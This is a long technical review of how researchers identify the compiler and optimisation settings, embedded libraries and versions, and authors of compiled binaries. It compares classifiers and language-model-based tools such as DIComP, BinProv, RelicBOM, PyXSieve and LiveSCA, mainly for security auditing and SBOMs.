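### Turning counts into a label

DIComP, the tool that Chen and colleagues built from these measurements, first disassembles the file. It then calculates each instruction's and register's share of the code and counts the functions of each length. A small neural network uses these numbers to choose between GCC and Clang. A second network, trained only on the chosen compiler's output, picks the optimisation level, and a third tries to pick the version. If the first network is wrong, the later steps use networks trained on the other compiler's output.

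Chen and colleagues trained the networks on 80% of their binaries and tested them on the rest, which came from different applications. The compiler choice was right every time. The results for optimisation levels were mixed:

| Level | GCC binaries labelled correctly | Clang binaries labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| O0 | 100% | 100% |
| O1 | 96% | 98% |
| O2 | 85% | 36% |
| O3 | 74% | 22% |
| Os | 97% | 96% |

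The tool averaged about 90% for GCC and 70% for Clang. For Clang at O3, it did hardly better than guessing at random among the five optimization levels. Leaving out function lengths raised Clang's average to 77%, so more features don't always help.

Compiler versions were harder still to identify, and Chen and colleagues say their version results aren't useful. Accuracy across the five versions they report ranged from 52% for Clang 3.9 to 95% for GCC 5. BinDiff, a tool that compares binaries, scored the output of Clang 3.9 and Clang 9 as 92.3% similar on average. It gave only 99.2% when it compared a version's output with itself.

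Microsoft's compiler versions may be easier to tell apart. Du and colleagues built 9,429 Windows binaries with Visual Studio 2017, 2019 and 2022 and trained classifiers to predict the 14 compiler IDs from the code alone. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.2%. But each classifier made a yes-or-no prediction on test data split evenly between the two answers, which is easier than naming the compiler of an arbitrary file. They also seem to have divided the data by binary rather than by project, so a classifier may have been trained and tested on different builds of the same program.

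### Learning from raw bytes

Unlike DIComP, BinProv doesn't depend on people choosing what to count or on a disassembler reading the file correctly. It cuts the section of the file that holds the instructions into pieces of, for example, 512 bytes. A byte's meaning depends on its neighbours. The byte `c3`, for instance, can be a complete "return" instruction or part of a longer one.

To learn such patterns, BinProv uses BERT, an early type of language model that uses the text on both sides of each word. This version has about 80 million parameters and treats bytes as words. In the first stage of training, the software hides or changes a fifth of the bytes, and the model learns to predict the originals. It learns to represent each byte as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the byte's context. In the second stage, He and colleagues trained it on pieces with known labels, with one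 classifier for the compiler and another for optimization levels O0 to O3. BinProv then gives each function or file the most common label among its pieces.

Their data consisted of 7,065 binaries from 51 GNU software packages. The main results are for x86-64, the processor design in most PCs and servers:

| Question | One piece | One function | Whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC or Clang? | 95.5% | 99.98% | 100% |
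| Low (O0, O1) or high (O2, O3)? | 98.9% | 99.4% | 100% |
| O2 or O3? | 83.6% | 94.7% | 99.8% |

Voting helps because a file contains many pieces, so most of the errors get outvoted. Short programs benefit less. Most of the binaries on which the model was over 85% accurate had more than 100 pieces, or roughly 50 kilobytes of code. Helper functions vary with the compiler but hardly at all with the optimisation level. Using only helper functions to identify the compiler raised accuracy by 0.4%, and removing them before predicting the optimisation level raised it by 2.1%.

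These scores are probably higher than an analyst would get in practice. BinProv can only choose between GCC and Clang, so it would mislabel a program built with Microsoft's compiler. Its training and test binaries were different files from the same 51 packages, and programs in one package often share code. DIComP was trained and tested on separate applications, which may explain some of the gap between the two tools on O2 and O3.

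The mix of test files also affects a classifier's score. Du, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Recovery of Fine-grained Compiler Artifacts at the Binary Level*, retested NeuralCI, an earlier classifier, on 15 combinations of compiler, version and optimization level. Its F1 score fell from 83.5% to 76.6% once every combination had the same number of functions. Their own simpler classifier scored 83.2% on the balanced data, with O2 and O3 merged into one label.

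### Why one label per file can be wrong

BinProv's voting assumes that a whole file has one optimisation level. Among the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub, He and colleagues found that 90 used a single level throughout, and six more used several levels but only one per binary. One large exception was the Linux kernel, where their build used O2 39,102 times, Os 453 times, O3 50 times and O0 twice.

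The survey also covers only projects built from source with their own settings. A vendor may link in a library that another company compiled years earlier with a different compiler. A majority vote would then give the main program's settings and hide the library's, even though the library may be the part an auditor cares about.

Even a correctly identified optimisation level leaves out much of what the compiler did. Compilers optimise in passes, each of which makes one kind of change, such as removing calculations whose results the program never uses. The level only determines which passes are available. LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, applies them according to the code and the target processor, so two functions in the same file can be optimised quite differently at the same level. For example, a function without loops won't undergo loop optimisations.

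Compiler optimization can affect security. A password tool that comes with the Apache web server (httpd) copies a password into temporary memory and then overwrites it with zeros. Because nothing reads those zeros, Clang deletes the instruction that writes them when it compiles the tool at O3. The password then stays in memory after the function ends, as Du and colleagues confirmed by running the program, and an attacker with another way to read memory could find it. An auditor who knows only that the code was compiled at O3 knows that such a deletion is possible, but needs to know whether it happened in this function.

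Du and colleagues therefore predicted individual passes for each function. They modified Clang 14 to log every pass that changed a function, then compiled four open-source projects at O0 to O3. This gave them 149,814 functions in 552 binaries. After disassembling the code, they replaced addresses and constants, which vary from program to program, with placeholders. The features were yes-or-no facts, such as whether a function contains a certain instruction, register or pair of neighbouring instructions. For each of 83 passes, they trained a separate set of decision trees to predict whether that pass had changed the function.

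The average F1 score was 92.1%, and the score for the pass that deletes unused writes, as in the password example, was 85.7%. Some of this success came from spotting unoptimised code. For one pass that removes unused instructions, the most useful feature was a pair of instructions that Clang normally puts at the start of unoptimised functions. The pass never runs at O0, so a classifier can rule it out for those functions without finding any trace of it.

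Scores fell in a tougher 2023 follow-up, in which Du and colleagues used a larger collection and kept the training and test programs separate. The average F1 score was 84.4% over 68 passes, and the score for the pass that deletes unused writes dropped to 59.9%. The researchers think separating the programs probably explains the lower scores. The follow-up is much closer than the first test to what an investigator faces with an unknown binary.

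Better classifiers can't remove all of the remaining error. *On the Role of Pre-trained Embeddings in Binary Code Analysis* (2025) points out that O2 and O3 turn some functions into exactly the same instructions, and nobody can recover the original level from those. Different compilers can also produce identical instructions, as in the function that adds two numbers. When O2 and O3 produce the same code, "O2 or O3" is a more accurate answer than either level alone, but a classifier that must choose one label can't give it.

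Some newer work allows for files that mix optimization levels. *Source-Free Detection and Impact Analysis of Compiler Optimization Problems in Mobile Applications* (2026) describes OptDetect, which labels a library in blocks of 2,048 bytes. It assigns the library a single level only if that level reaches 90%, and otherwise reports a mixture such as "O1/O2 mixed".

Differences within a file can also help an analyst find where a library begins and ends. Functions from one library tend to show signs of similar compiler passes, because they are usually compiled together. Du and colleagues used this to choose among possible ways of dividing a small server program into groups of related functions. In 72 of the 86 groups, all the functions came from the same source. The result is promising but preliminary, because they tested only one program, which they had written themselves.

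### What changes on ARM

ARM processors run most phones and much embedded equipment, so firmware auditors will often encounter them. Compiler identification seems to be somewhat easier on ARM than on x86-64. All 64-bit ARM instructions have the same length, while x86-64 instructions vary in length, so cutting an x86-64 file into pieces can split an instruction in two. BinProv labelled 98.8% of single ARM pieces with the right compiler, compared with 95.5% on x86-64. When distinguishing O2 from O3, it was right 87.5% of the time on ARM and 83.6% on x86-64.

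Compilers also use registers differently on ARM. In *Revisiting Lightweight Compiler Provenance Recovery on ARM Binaries*, Kim, Genkin and Leach compared 976 pairs of binaries, each compiled from the same source code for x86-64 and 32-bit ARM. In more than 70% of pairs, the main function used between one and five more registers on ARM, which gives more room for compiler-specific patterns to appear.

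Kim and colleagues then adapted DIComP's method to ARM. They counted the registers an instruction reads and the registers it writes separately, gave extra weight to unusual instructions and dropped function lengths. A simple linear classifier reached over 99% accuracy, matching a much larger neural network that works on raw bytes, and trained 583 times faster. The classifier was also nearly perfect at recognising CompCert, a compiler that has been mathematically proved correct and that Airbus uses for flight-control software.

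The study also found overfitting in the larger network's dataset that earlier researchers had missed. A model could score well by learning peculiarities of those files. Near-perfect scores in this field therefore need checking on programs from other sources, on both ARM and x86-64.

### No direct test of a general language model

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a general language model which compiler or settings produced a binary, so there are no scores to compare with those of trained classifiers. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, covers compiler provenance, but its example is a method that converts binaries into images and classifies them with a computer-vision model. Yu and colleagues reviewed uses of language models on binaries in November 2026 and listed decompilation, firmware analysis and several ways to identify components,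 but not toolchain identification.

Researchers still train classifiers for the task. *Pretraining on Call Graphs* (August 2026) predicts one of five optimisation levels for each function, using about 1.4 million functions. It trains a single extra layer on embeddings from specialised models, and uses compiler identification to test how much low-level detail those embeddings keep.

Several studies of general models are closely related but didn't test whether the models could identify the compiler or its settings. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Binary Code Understanding* (2025) tested models on code at different optimisation levels but didn't require them to name the level. SRE-Bench didn't either, and optimisation barely affected the strongest models there.

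*Behavioral Embeddings of Programs* (2025) compared general models with one trained for a compiler task. The models received a program in LLVM's intermediate form, which exists only during compilation, and had to predict which optimisation pass from a list would work best. Some of the best general models, including gpt-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3, had the right answer among their first five choices about 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the specialised model. Choosing a good optimisation for a program is a different task from recognising one in a finished binary, so these figures don't measure how well models can identify a binary's compiler or settings. The models are also more than a year old.

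Nova+ is a specialised language model that learned to identify a compiler's optimization level. In *Nova+*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) took StarCoder, a model trained on source code, and trained it further on about 2 million functions in assembly language. In one exercise, the model was given a function's source code and assembly side by side and asked, "What optimization level does the compiler use?" The expected answer was a level from O0 to O3. This was much easier than fingerprinting, because an investigator normally has no source code. Jiang and colleagues used the exercise to improve the model at other jobs, such as finding similar functions and recovering source code. Their work doesn't show what a general model could do without such training.

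A direct test would have to separate binaries that still contain the `.comment` line from those that don't. An agent that lists a file's strings may find that line in its first step, so a high score on such files wouldn't show that it can recognise a compiler from instructions. A general model could have one advantage over the classifiers, since it can answer "unknown" or name a compiler outside a predefined list. Nobody seems to have measured how often it would do so correctly.

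An agent might not need to recognise the compiler itself. DIComP's networks take up about one megabyte and labelled roughly 2,400 test binaries in 0.06 seconds, so a harness could probably offer a similar classifier as a tool. The agent would then depend on the experts who chose the classifier's labels and training files. It would also need to notice when a file came from a compiler that wasn't in the training data.

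## Identifying libraries and their versions

Researchers have tested language models directly on identifying libraries, but they don't seem to have done the same for compilers. An auditor needs each library's name and version for a software bill of materials (SBOM), and attackers can use the same information to choose targets.

Some binaries contain a list of their own components. Go programs include one, along with their build settings and version-control details. Rust programmers can add a similar list by building with cargo-auditable, which stores a program's dependencies in a section of the file. A newer Linux convention puts the package's identity in a note inside the binary. Yu and colleagues point out that these records are optional or specific to one language, and that most C and C++ code has nothing like them. For that code, a tool has to rely on leftover text or on the machine instructions.

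### Rules and reference databases

The simplest tools combine a list of product names with hand-written rules for finding each product's version. CVE Binary Tool, an open-source scanner, has a separate checker for each product. A checker for curl could look for the text "libcurl/" followed by a number. The firmware analyser EMBA also uses version rules, and Syft, a popular SBOM generator, has them for a fixed set of programs. Adding a product takes little work because nobody has to compile anything, but somebody has to write the rule.

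Other tools compare a binary's code with a database of compiled libraries. *LibDB* (2022) describes one that stores features of each library's functions, together with a graph of which functions call which. Text and constants alone aren't distinctive enough to identify a library in a large database, because different libraries often share them.

*DERED* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison by sorting instructions into seven kinds, such as arithmetic, comparisons and jumps, and counting how often each kind follows each of the seven. The counts for each function form a seven-by-seven table, whatever the function's length. A neural network compares the tables of two functions and treats the functions as a match if their similarity exceeds 0.65. The tool then compares the groups of functions that the matched functions call. The broad categories hide many differences between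 processors and compilers, which helps when the database copy and the unknown copy come from different toolchains.

Two programs can also match because both contain code from the same library. Chang and colleagues give the example of minizip and lzbench, which both include code from the compression library bzip2. A tool with lzbench in its database may report that minizip contains lzbench, and then warn about lzbench's security flaws. To prevent this, DERED checks how central the shared code is in each program's call graph and how it connects to the functions the file exports. Its F1 score for detecting libraries was 97.7% on a dataset that included such cases.

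Neither approach can identify a library that is missing from its rules or its database. It will either return no answer or, worse, name a similar library. This matters most for firmware, since vendors' private components rarely appear in any public list.

Even known libraries are hard to detect. *Understanding the Limitations of C/C++ Binary Third-Party Library Detection Tool* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven academic and commercial tools on 38,228 cases covering 1,873 libraries. Average recall was below 60% and precision was around 75%. According to Yu and colleagues, the open-source tools' databases contained every library in the test, so missing entries can't explain those tools' low scores. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the loss of source-code features during compilation and the large overlap between libraries, which often do similar jobs or include each other's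 code.

### How RelicBOM reads a file

In November 2026, Yu and colleagues presented RelicBOM, which uses a language model to suggest which components a binary contains, without limiting the suggestions to a list. It then applies fixed rules to select which suggestions to report. The tool handles only Linux ELF files.

The team's worked example is `wcsinfo`, a small program from the astronomy package Astrometry.net. It contains a copy of QFITS, a library for a common astronomical file format, so its SBOM should list Astrometry.net 0.93 and QFITS 6.2.0. The program also loads three libraries when it runs, including the scientific library GSL.

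RelicBOM first collects every run of at least four printable characters, which gives 2,251 pieces of text for `wcsinfo`. It packs them into 44 blocks and converts each block into an embedding to search them by meaning. For the first model call, it retrieves the 16 blocks that best match questions about the software's identity, implementation and release. One piece of text describes the program as part of the Astrometry.net suite, and the number 0.93 appears separately. The name QFITS and the number 6.2.0 also appear in different places. The file also contains misleading numbers, such as the 27 in `libgsl.so.27`, which identifies an interface rather than a release.

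The model then goes through the evidence in two separate passes. Both start by running CVE Binary Tool's checkers, which find nothing in this file. The model proposes library names without versions, and a scoring rule removes those that the retrieved text doesn't support. In one pass, the rule removed cfitsio, a related astronomy library that the file never mentions. The model probably proposed it because the surrounding text is about astronomy.

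One pass then maps each remaining name to a catalogue of 130,087 products taken from vulnerability data. The catalogue doesn't include Astrometry.net. The open pass instead keeps the names as the model wrote them. Mapping can also introduce errors. The library msgpack-c is missing from the catalogue too, and the mapping replaced its correct name with gpac, an unrelated product with a similar name.

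In both passes, the model then checks the candidates against newly retrieved text and writes records that pair products with versions. Each of the three stages searches the blocks again, with questions suited to that stage.

A final check, which uses no model, compares the records from both passes with the file's text, its name and its list of libraries to load. For `wcsinfo`, it accepts Astrometry.net 0.93 and QFITS 6.2.0 as components and lists GSL separately as a library that the program loads. The model had derived GSL version 2.7 from `libgsl.so.27`, but 2.7 appears in the file only as part of a C library label, so the check deletes the version number. It puts names that appear in the text without enough support on another list for manual review.

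### The test on 1,173 Debian files

Yu and colleagues tested how well RelicBOM could name the project each file came from, using 1,173 files from 718 projects in Debian, a Linux distribution. They chose projects missing from both the product catalogue and the database of BLADE, another recent detector. They replaced the file names with meaningless codes before any model saw them.

RelicBOM named the right project for 464 files, or 39.6%. BLADE identified three, EMBA one, and CVE Binary Tool and Syft none. The team expected the other tools to fail because it had chosen files that their references didn't cover. The comparison shows that those tools can do little with unfamiliar software, but not how they compare on common libraries such as zlib.

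Finding the release was harder. Of the 464 files, 418 had a known release, and RelicBOM gave the right one for 186 (44.5%). Including the files whose project it missed, it got both project and release right for 186 of 1,066 files, about one in six. When it gave a release for a correctly named project, the release was right 78.2% of the time.

These figures measure how well the tool identifies the project that produced a file, not how well it finds the libraries inside it. For `wcsinfo`, only Astrometry.net counted towards recall. Debian's records don't list every embedded library, so nobody knows how many libraries like QFITS the tool missed. Naming each file's project is still useful for firmware, where many components are separate files.

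Precision better shows how the tool handles embedded libraries. The team examined 1,157 records and judged 911 correct, or 78.7%, but 771 of those correct records named only the project or the file itself. Another 381 records named something else that appeared in the text, and one researcher checked whether its code was in the file. It was in only 140 cases, or 37%, and some of those were parts of the same project or other names for it. An auditor looking for embedded libraries should expect precision closer to 37% than to 78.7%.

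The fixed check can't prevent most of these errors because it never examines the instructions. It can confirm that a name and a version appear in the file, but not that the library's code is there. An agent with a decompiler could look for that code, as in the zlib example earlier, but RelicBOM doesn't include that step.

### Where the lost answers went

In 198 of the 1,173 files, the project's name never appeared in the text, so a tool that reads only text had almost no chance of identifying the project. RelicBOM identified the project in 47.5% of the remaining 975. It did better (61.2%) on shared libraries whose name was recorded in the field that Linux provides for this purpose.

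Version numbers were missing even more often. Only 42.6% of the files with a known version contained that version in their text. When one piece of text gave both the name and the version, RelicBOM reported the right version for 89.3% of the projects it had found. When the two appeared separately, it did so for only 57.1%, since a number on its own could belong to another component. For 168 of the projects it found, the version wasn't in the text. RelicBOM correctly left the version blank for 132 of these and gave a wrong one for the other 36.

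The team also removed parts of the tool one at a time to see how much each contributed:

| Version of RelicBOM | Projects found | Right release, among those found | Records per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 39.6% | 44.5% | 1.10 |
| Without the open pass | 9.5% | 31.2% | 0.51 |
| Without the catalogue pass | 38.4% | 44.8% | 0.96 |
| Without sorting by evidence | 54.7% | 34.9% | 6.47 |
| Without comparing file names | 29.2% | 60.0% | 0.84 |

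The open pass found most of the projects. The catalogue pass added little, but the test included no products from the catalogue, so that pass would presumably help more on ordinary software.

Without the sorting step, the tool found more projects but produced nearly six times as many records. These records included 5,016 libraries that the files only load and 93 records that automatic checks proved wrong. The complete version kept the extra correct names on its separate lists of loaded libraries and unconfirmed names.

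The file-name comparison accounts for about a quarter of the successes. The model never had access to the original names, but the final check used them. In 122 cases, the check accepted a project without a release because the model's suggestion resembled the file's name. If a vendor renamed its files, this evidence would be lost and recall would be closer to 29%.

RelicBOM used one model throughout, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that can run on a single graphics card. Yu and colleagues report no run with a stronger one. Without the sorting step, the tool named the right project for only about 640 files, although 975 contained the name. In roughly a third of the files that named their project, either the text retrieved for the model didn't include the name or the model didn't suggest it. A frontier model might do better, especially if it could search the text itself, but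 it couldn't find names or releases that the text doesn't contain.

The small model makes the tool cheap to run. A file took about six model calls and half a minute, and cost $0.0047. At that rate, analyzing firmware with 1,000 files, four at a time, would cost under $5 and take a little over two hours. The team estimates that each file would take about a minute on a local graphics card, an option for companies that can't send confidential firmware to an outside provider.

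### Results on real firmware

Yu and colleagues also ran RelicBOM on 101 proprietary firmware images from network security appliances and two car manufacturers or suppliers. It reported 193 different products. CVE Binary Tool reported 37 of these and EMBA reported 28. Neither reported the remaining 148, which included industrial control software, network discovery services and small open-source libraries such as giflib.

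Two security researchers checked all 148 and found evidence for each in the binaries. This result isn't directly comparable to the 78.7% precision on Debian because the standards were different. The researchers checked whether the product and version followed from the evidence in the file, while the reviewer of the disputed Debian records had to decide whether the component's code was present.

In one of the team's examples, a file called `libIMGegl.so` looks like a graphics library, but its text includes `qnx6.5.0-sp1`, a release of the QNX operating system. RelicBOM reported the operating system and its version. That helps someone who wants to know what the device runs, but the text may only show which system the library was built for. In the Debian test, the team counted records that named an operating system as errors.

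No complete component lists exist for these images, so the team couldn't measure recall. Of the products RelicBOM reported, 77% appeared in no other tool's output, but that figure excludes products that the other tools found and RelicBOM missed. The team had also developed some of RelicBOM's scoring rules on automotive firmware, which may have helped it on the automotive images.

### A model that judges candidates

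BLADE gives the language model a narrower job. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the tool searches a database for libraries that share text or function names with the binary. A model then accepts or rejects each candidate based on its identity, other details and overlap with the binary. The version of BLADE in the Debian test had 3,905 libraries in its database and used the same small model as RelicBOM.

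BLADE's published precision and recall were high, but its database had been built to cover every library in the test. The model can choose only from the libraries that the search retrieves, and when the right one is missing, BLADE sometimes reports a related library instead. A better model could improve precision by rejecting more of these wrong candidates, but it couldn't add the missing library.

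*Co2FuLL* (2025) divides the work in the same way for single functions. The system ranks possible matches by their content and connections to surrounding code, then has a model compare the unknown function with each of the top candidates. Using the model only for a close reading of a few candidates is reasonable, since having it compare a function with every entry in a large database would be slow and expensive.

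### A model that writes version rules

A model can also write the rules that a simpler tool uses. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) introduces PyXSieve, which identifies compiled libraries inside Python packages. Many packages include their own copies of libraries such as OpenSSL, and ordinary vulnerability scanners often miss these copies.

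The researchers began by studying how the 50 most frequently included libraries store their versions:

| How the library stores its version | Libraries |
|---|---|
| Text that also identifies the library, such as "libcurl/8.19.0" | 12 |
| A bare number in text form, with nothing to identify it | 15 |
| Integers or other packed data | 18 |
| Not stored in the binary | 5 |

A text search works reliably only for the first 12. For another 33, the version is in the file, but extracting it requires knowing where it is or how to decode it. The image library libpng contains its own version as bare text along with the version of zlib, so a search can easily return the wrong one. The font library FreeType stores its version as three integers. Both libraries have a function that returns the version, and a short program can load either library and call that function.

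Alexopoulos and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write such programs. For each library, they gave the model the names of the library and its project and one sample binary, but not the version. The model studied the project's source code, looked for a suitable function or variable in the binary, and wrote the program. The team accepted a program only if it gave the right version for every binary in a separate set whose versions were known.

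The model produced acceptable rules for 657 of 805 libraries, at a total cost of $77. The other 148 probably don't store a version. To check the results, the researchers took 97 library files from the ten most common security-relevant libraries and traced how the package maintainers had built them. PyXSieve identified the correct version of all 97. It was much more accurate than RelicBOM, but its task was easier because the model knew the library's name and could read its source code. The prompt also included instructions based on the researchers' study of the 50 libraries, so an expert had already worked out a general method.

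PyXSieve uses these rules for only some files. It first computes a hash, a short code that identifies exact content, from the parts of a library that Python's packaging tools leave unchanged. It then looks for that hash in a database of libraries from Linux distributions. A match identifies the distribution's package as well as the release. The release number alone can be misleading, because distributions often fix security flaws without changing it. For example, Debian 9 has OpenSSL 1.1.0l with fixes for 25 flaws discovered after that release. An SBOM that listed only "OpenSSL 1.1.0l" could cause false alarms for all 25.

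PyXSieve identified 216 of the 217 binaries in one set and produced no false reports of known flaws. For each of the four other tools tested, at most 32.9% of the reported flaws applied. PyXSieve's result mostly reflects the hash lookup, which identified 188 of the binaries. The team also used that lookup to establish the correct answers for those 188, so the test partly compared PyXSieve with itself. An exact match is unlikely to be wrong, but the 97 files are better evidence for the rules that the model wrote. BinaryAI, a commercial tool that compares code, gave the exact release for 17 of the 29 binaries in the set that maintainers had built from source.

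PyXSieve suits libraries that come as separate files and would be less useful for an unknown firmware file. It takes the library's name from the file name, and its rules work best when another program can load the library and call its functions. Library code that a linker has copied into a stripped program has no file name of its own, and the function that returns the version may be missing.

### A model that searches the web

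*Drop the Golden Apples* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents LiveSCA, which uses the web as its reference to avoid maintaining a database, which is particularly hard for C and C++ because their libraries are scattered across many websites. LiveSCA uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in five roles.

The search begins with the file's name and its longer pieces of text. The first agent picks search terms and collects two pages of Google results. A second summarises the web pages, and a third ranks them by how well they match the evidence, trying to put the original project ahead of copies and forum discussions. A fourth agent checks the best pages independently. If they don't match, it gives its reasons and the search starts again, for up to three rounds. The last agent writes a description of the library.

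Zhang and colleagues tested LiveSCA on one file from each of 108 libraries taken from the 100 most popular Android apps. It found the right home page or code repository for 64 of them, or 59%, and never returned a wrong page. Most of the failures came from problems with the web rather than the model's reasoning. Network errors stopped six searches, 26 led to pages that no longer existed, and manual searches for the remaining 12 also found nothing. In the 38 searches that finished without finding a page, LiveSCA still gave information about the vendor.

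The file name made this task easier than RelicBOM's, because Android developers often name a library file after the library. LiveSCA also doesn't identify versions. It discards text shorter than ten characters, which would remove a bare number such as the 0.93 in `wcsinfo`. A current model with a better search tool would probably find more of the pages, but private components don't have any.

Searching by name also causes confusion when a name has more than one meaning. In a separate test on source code, LiveSCA searched for a C library called semver and returned a website about Semantic Versioning, the numbering scheme that the library implements. The checking agent probably accepted the page because it matched the search terms very well.

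### When the text is gone

None of these systems uses a model to identify a library from its machine instructions alone. RelicBOM and LiveSCA rely on text, and BLADE gives its model only libraries that share text or function names with the file. If a developer removes the identifying text from a statically linked library, mostly code remains.

Language models can help compare such code. In *Beyond Embeddings*, Gagnon, Ding and colleagues (2025) had a model read a function in assembly language and write a structured description of it, including its inputs, constants, loops and likely purpose. Analysts can search these descriptions as ordinary text and see why two functions matched. The right function came first in 42% of searches across different processors, compared with 39% for trained embedding models, and in 62% of searches across different optimisation levels, compared with 34%. Larger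 language models gave better results, which suggests that current frontier models could improve on these figures.

Some of the same researchers followed this in 2026 with *Practical Source Code Recovery from Binary Functions Using Anchor-Based Retrieval and LLM Reasoning*. Yu and colleagues, two of whom worked on that paper, describe it as a way to retrieve the source code a binary function was compiled from. If the retrieved source is right, it also identifies the library, but the search can succeed only if that source, or something very close to it, is available to retrieve.

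A frontier model might not need a database to identify the most common libraries. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 handled a modified gzip easily, which suggests that models may recognise well-known code from memory. But no published study seems to have tested whether a frontier agent can name the statically linked libraries in stripped programs with the identifying text removed.

A model that recognised a library would still have to identify its version. *LibvDiff* (2024) does this using differences in code between releases. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested it on 14 libraries that maintainers had built from source, after supplying it with 311 compiled versions of the five projects it had to recognise. It gave the exact release for five of the 14 libraries. A language model that has learned only roughly what a library's code looks like could easily give a neighbouring release instead.

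## Identifying the author

"Who wrote this binary?" can mean several things. An investigator who has programs by each suspect wants to know which of them wrote a new file. An analyst without suspects may only want to know whether the same person wrote two files. The victim of an attack usually cares more about which group was behind the malware than which individual wrote it, and that group may employ several programmers or buy its code from outsiders.

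The term "attribution" covers three tasks that need different evidence. Matching a file to a suspect requires samples of code that the suspect is known to have written. Checking whether two files share an author doesn't require such samples, but it doesn't identify the author either. Naming the group behind a piece of malware depends on much besides the code, such as the servers that the malware contacts. Most research on binaries concerns matching files to a list of suspects, and the best-known results are older than today's language models.

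### How habits reach the machine code

A stripped binary no longer has the author's comments, layout and choice of names, but programmers also differ in how they divide a problem into functions and which library calls they prefer. In *Who Wrote This Code?*, Rosenblum, Zhu and Miller (2011) compared two compiled programs that did the same job. One author wrote many small functions and used several C++ standard library classes, while the other put almost everything into a single C function. The difference was obvious in the programs' control-flow graphs, which map the possible paths through the code.

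The researchers first removed statically linked library code from 1,747 binaries, since the programmers hadn't written it. They then extracted about 609,000 simple features without trying to define style in advance. These included runs of three or four bytes, sequences of up to three instructions, small pieces of the control-flow graph and calls to outside libraries. The researchers ranked the features by how much each one reduced the uncertainty about the author, kept the top 1,900 and trained a classifier on them.

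The classifier named the right author 81% of the time with 10 candidates, 77% with 20 and 51% with 191, where random guessing would succeed about 0.5% of the time. It was better at producing a shortlist, placing the true author among its top five 81% of the time with 100 candidates.

Rosenblum and colleagues also tried to group programs by author without any suspects. Sorting programs by similarity can easily group them by what they do instead of who wrote them. To avoid this, the team used programs by 30 people to learn which differences reflect authorship, then grouped programs written by 10 others. Agreement with the true grouping rose from 0.51 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect. So some of the features that distinguish one set of programmers also distinguish another, but the groups were so rough that they could only give an investigator leads.

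### From 191 candidates to 600

Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues reported much higher scores in *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015; final version 2018). They used two disassemblers and added the Hex-Rays decompiler, whose C-like output let them measure grammatical structure, such as how a program declares variables or nests statements.

This gave them 705,000 features for 900 binaries by 100 programmers. A classifier that used all of them was right only about 30% of the time, because most features were absent from most programs. Keeping only the features most useful for identifying the author, fewer than 2,000, raised accuracy to 90%. Dropping features that largely duplicated others left 53 and raised accuracy to 96%. Choosing features on the same programs used for testing can inflate a score, so the team also tried the 53 features on 100 different programmers, and accuracy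 was again 96%.

The classifier was a random forest, a set of 500 decision trees that each vote for an author. With eight known binaries per person, it identified 99% of files correctly among 20 candidates, 96% among 100 and 83% among 600. With one known binary per person, accuracy among 100 candidates fell to 65%.

Caliskan and colleagues compiled every program with the same compiler and settings. Otherwise, the classifier might have learned to recognise the compiler instead of the author. They also assumed that the analyst would know the compiler and settings, so their method depends on identifying the toolchain first. The classifiers described earlier often had trouble identifying compiler versions and distinguishing O2 from O3.

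### Clues that had nothing to do with style

Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025) replicated the original method in *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, using programs from the same contest, and got 63% for 100 authors, compared with 96% in the original. The authors and tasks probably differed, because the original team had withheld its dataset for privacy reasons. The published code also contained only one of the two steps for selecting features, and the new team kept 200 features because 53 worked poorly.

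Scores also depended heavily on who the candidates were. Across five groups of 20 authors, average accuracy ranged from 70% to 89%.

Ali and colleagues looked at which features the classifier relied on. One of the two disassemblers, ndisasm, treats a whole file as instructions, including its text and symbol table. Of the 33 ndisasm features that mattered most, 29 came from parts of the file that contain no code. Six of those came from source file names that the compiler had copied into the binary. These included the contestant's user name, so the classifier was partly identifying authors by their user names. The original experiment used the same disassembler, so file names may have given away authors there too, but nobody can tell whether they did.

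The team reran the test with ndisasm restricted to the section that holds the program's code:

| Binaries | Caliskan and colleagues, 100 authors | Ali and colleagues, 20 authors | Ali and colleagues, 20 authors, ndisasm on code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 96% | 82% | 68% |
| O1 | 93% | 81% | 57% |
| O2 | 89% | 79% | 54% |
| O3 | 89% | 80% | 54% |
| Unoptimised, stripped | 72% | 58% | Not reported |

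In the middle column, optimisation appears to do almost no harm. In the last column, where ndisasm could read only code, it lowered scores by 11 to 14 percentage points. This suggests that the classifier in the middle column relies on text and symbols, most of which stay the same when optimisation changes the instructions.

Even the figures in the last column are probably higher than they would be in practice, because the other tools could still read symbols. Neither team reports a score for binaries that were both optimised and stripped, as most commercial software is. For 20 authors, that score would presumably be below 54% but still far above the 5% expected from guessing, so some style does seem to survive compilation.

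Ali and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a 2021 deep-learning system with very high reported accuracy, even on stripped binaries. The system may have relied on error messages and other text that compilation leaves intact. They couldn't check because neither its code nor its data is available.

### Why contest programs are easier

All of these figures come from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems. This is useful for research because a classifier can't identify an author by recognising what a program does.

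In other ways, the contest makes identifying an author easier than it would be in an investigation. Each program has one author and uses little or no outside code. Contestants also tend to copy their own snippets between entries, so a classifier may be matching pasted code. People with nine entries had lasted longer in the contest than most, so they were probably more skilled, and Caliskan and colleagues found that skilled programmers are easier to identify.

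Shared code makes authors much harder to identify. Rosenblum and colleagues also tested student projects from an operating-systems course, where the teachers supplied partly written programs and strict specifications. Accuracy for 20 authors fell to 38%, partly because each student had written fewer programs. Caliskan and colleagues reached 65% accuracy for 50 programmers on open-source code from GitHub, but they used only projects with a single contributor and examined the object files before the linker had added any library code.

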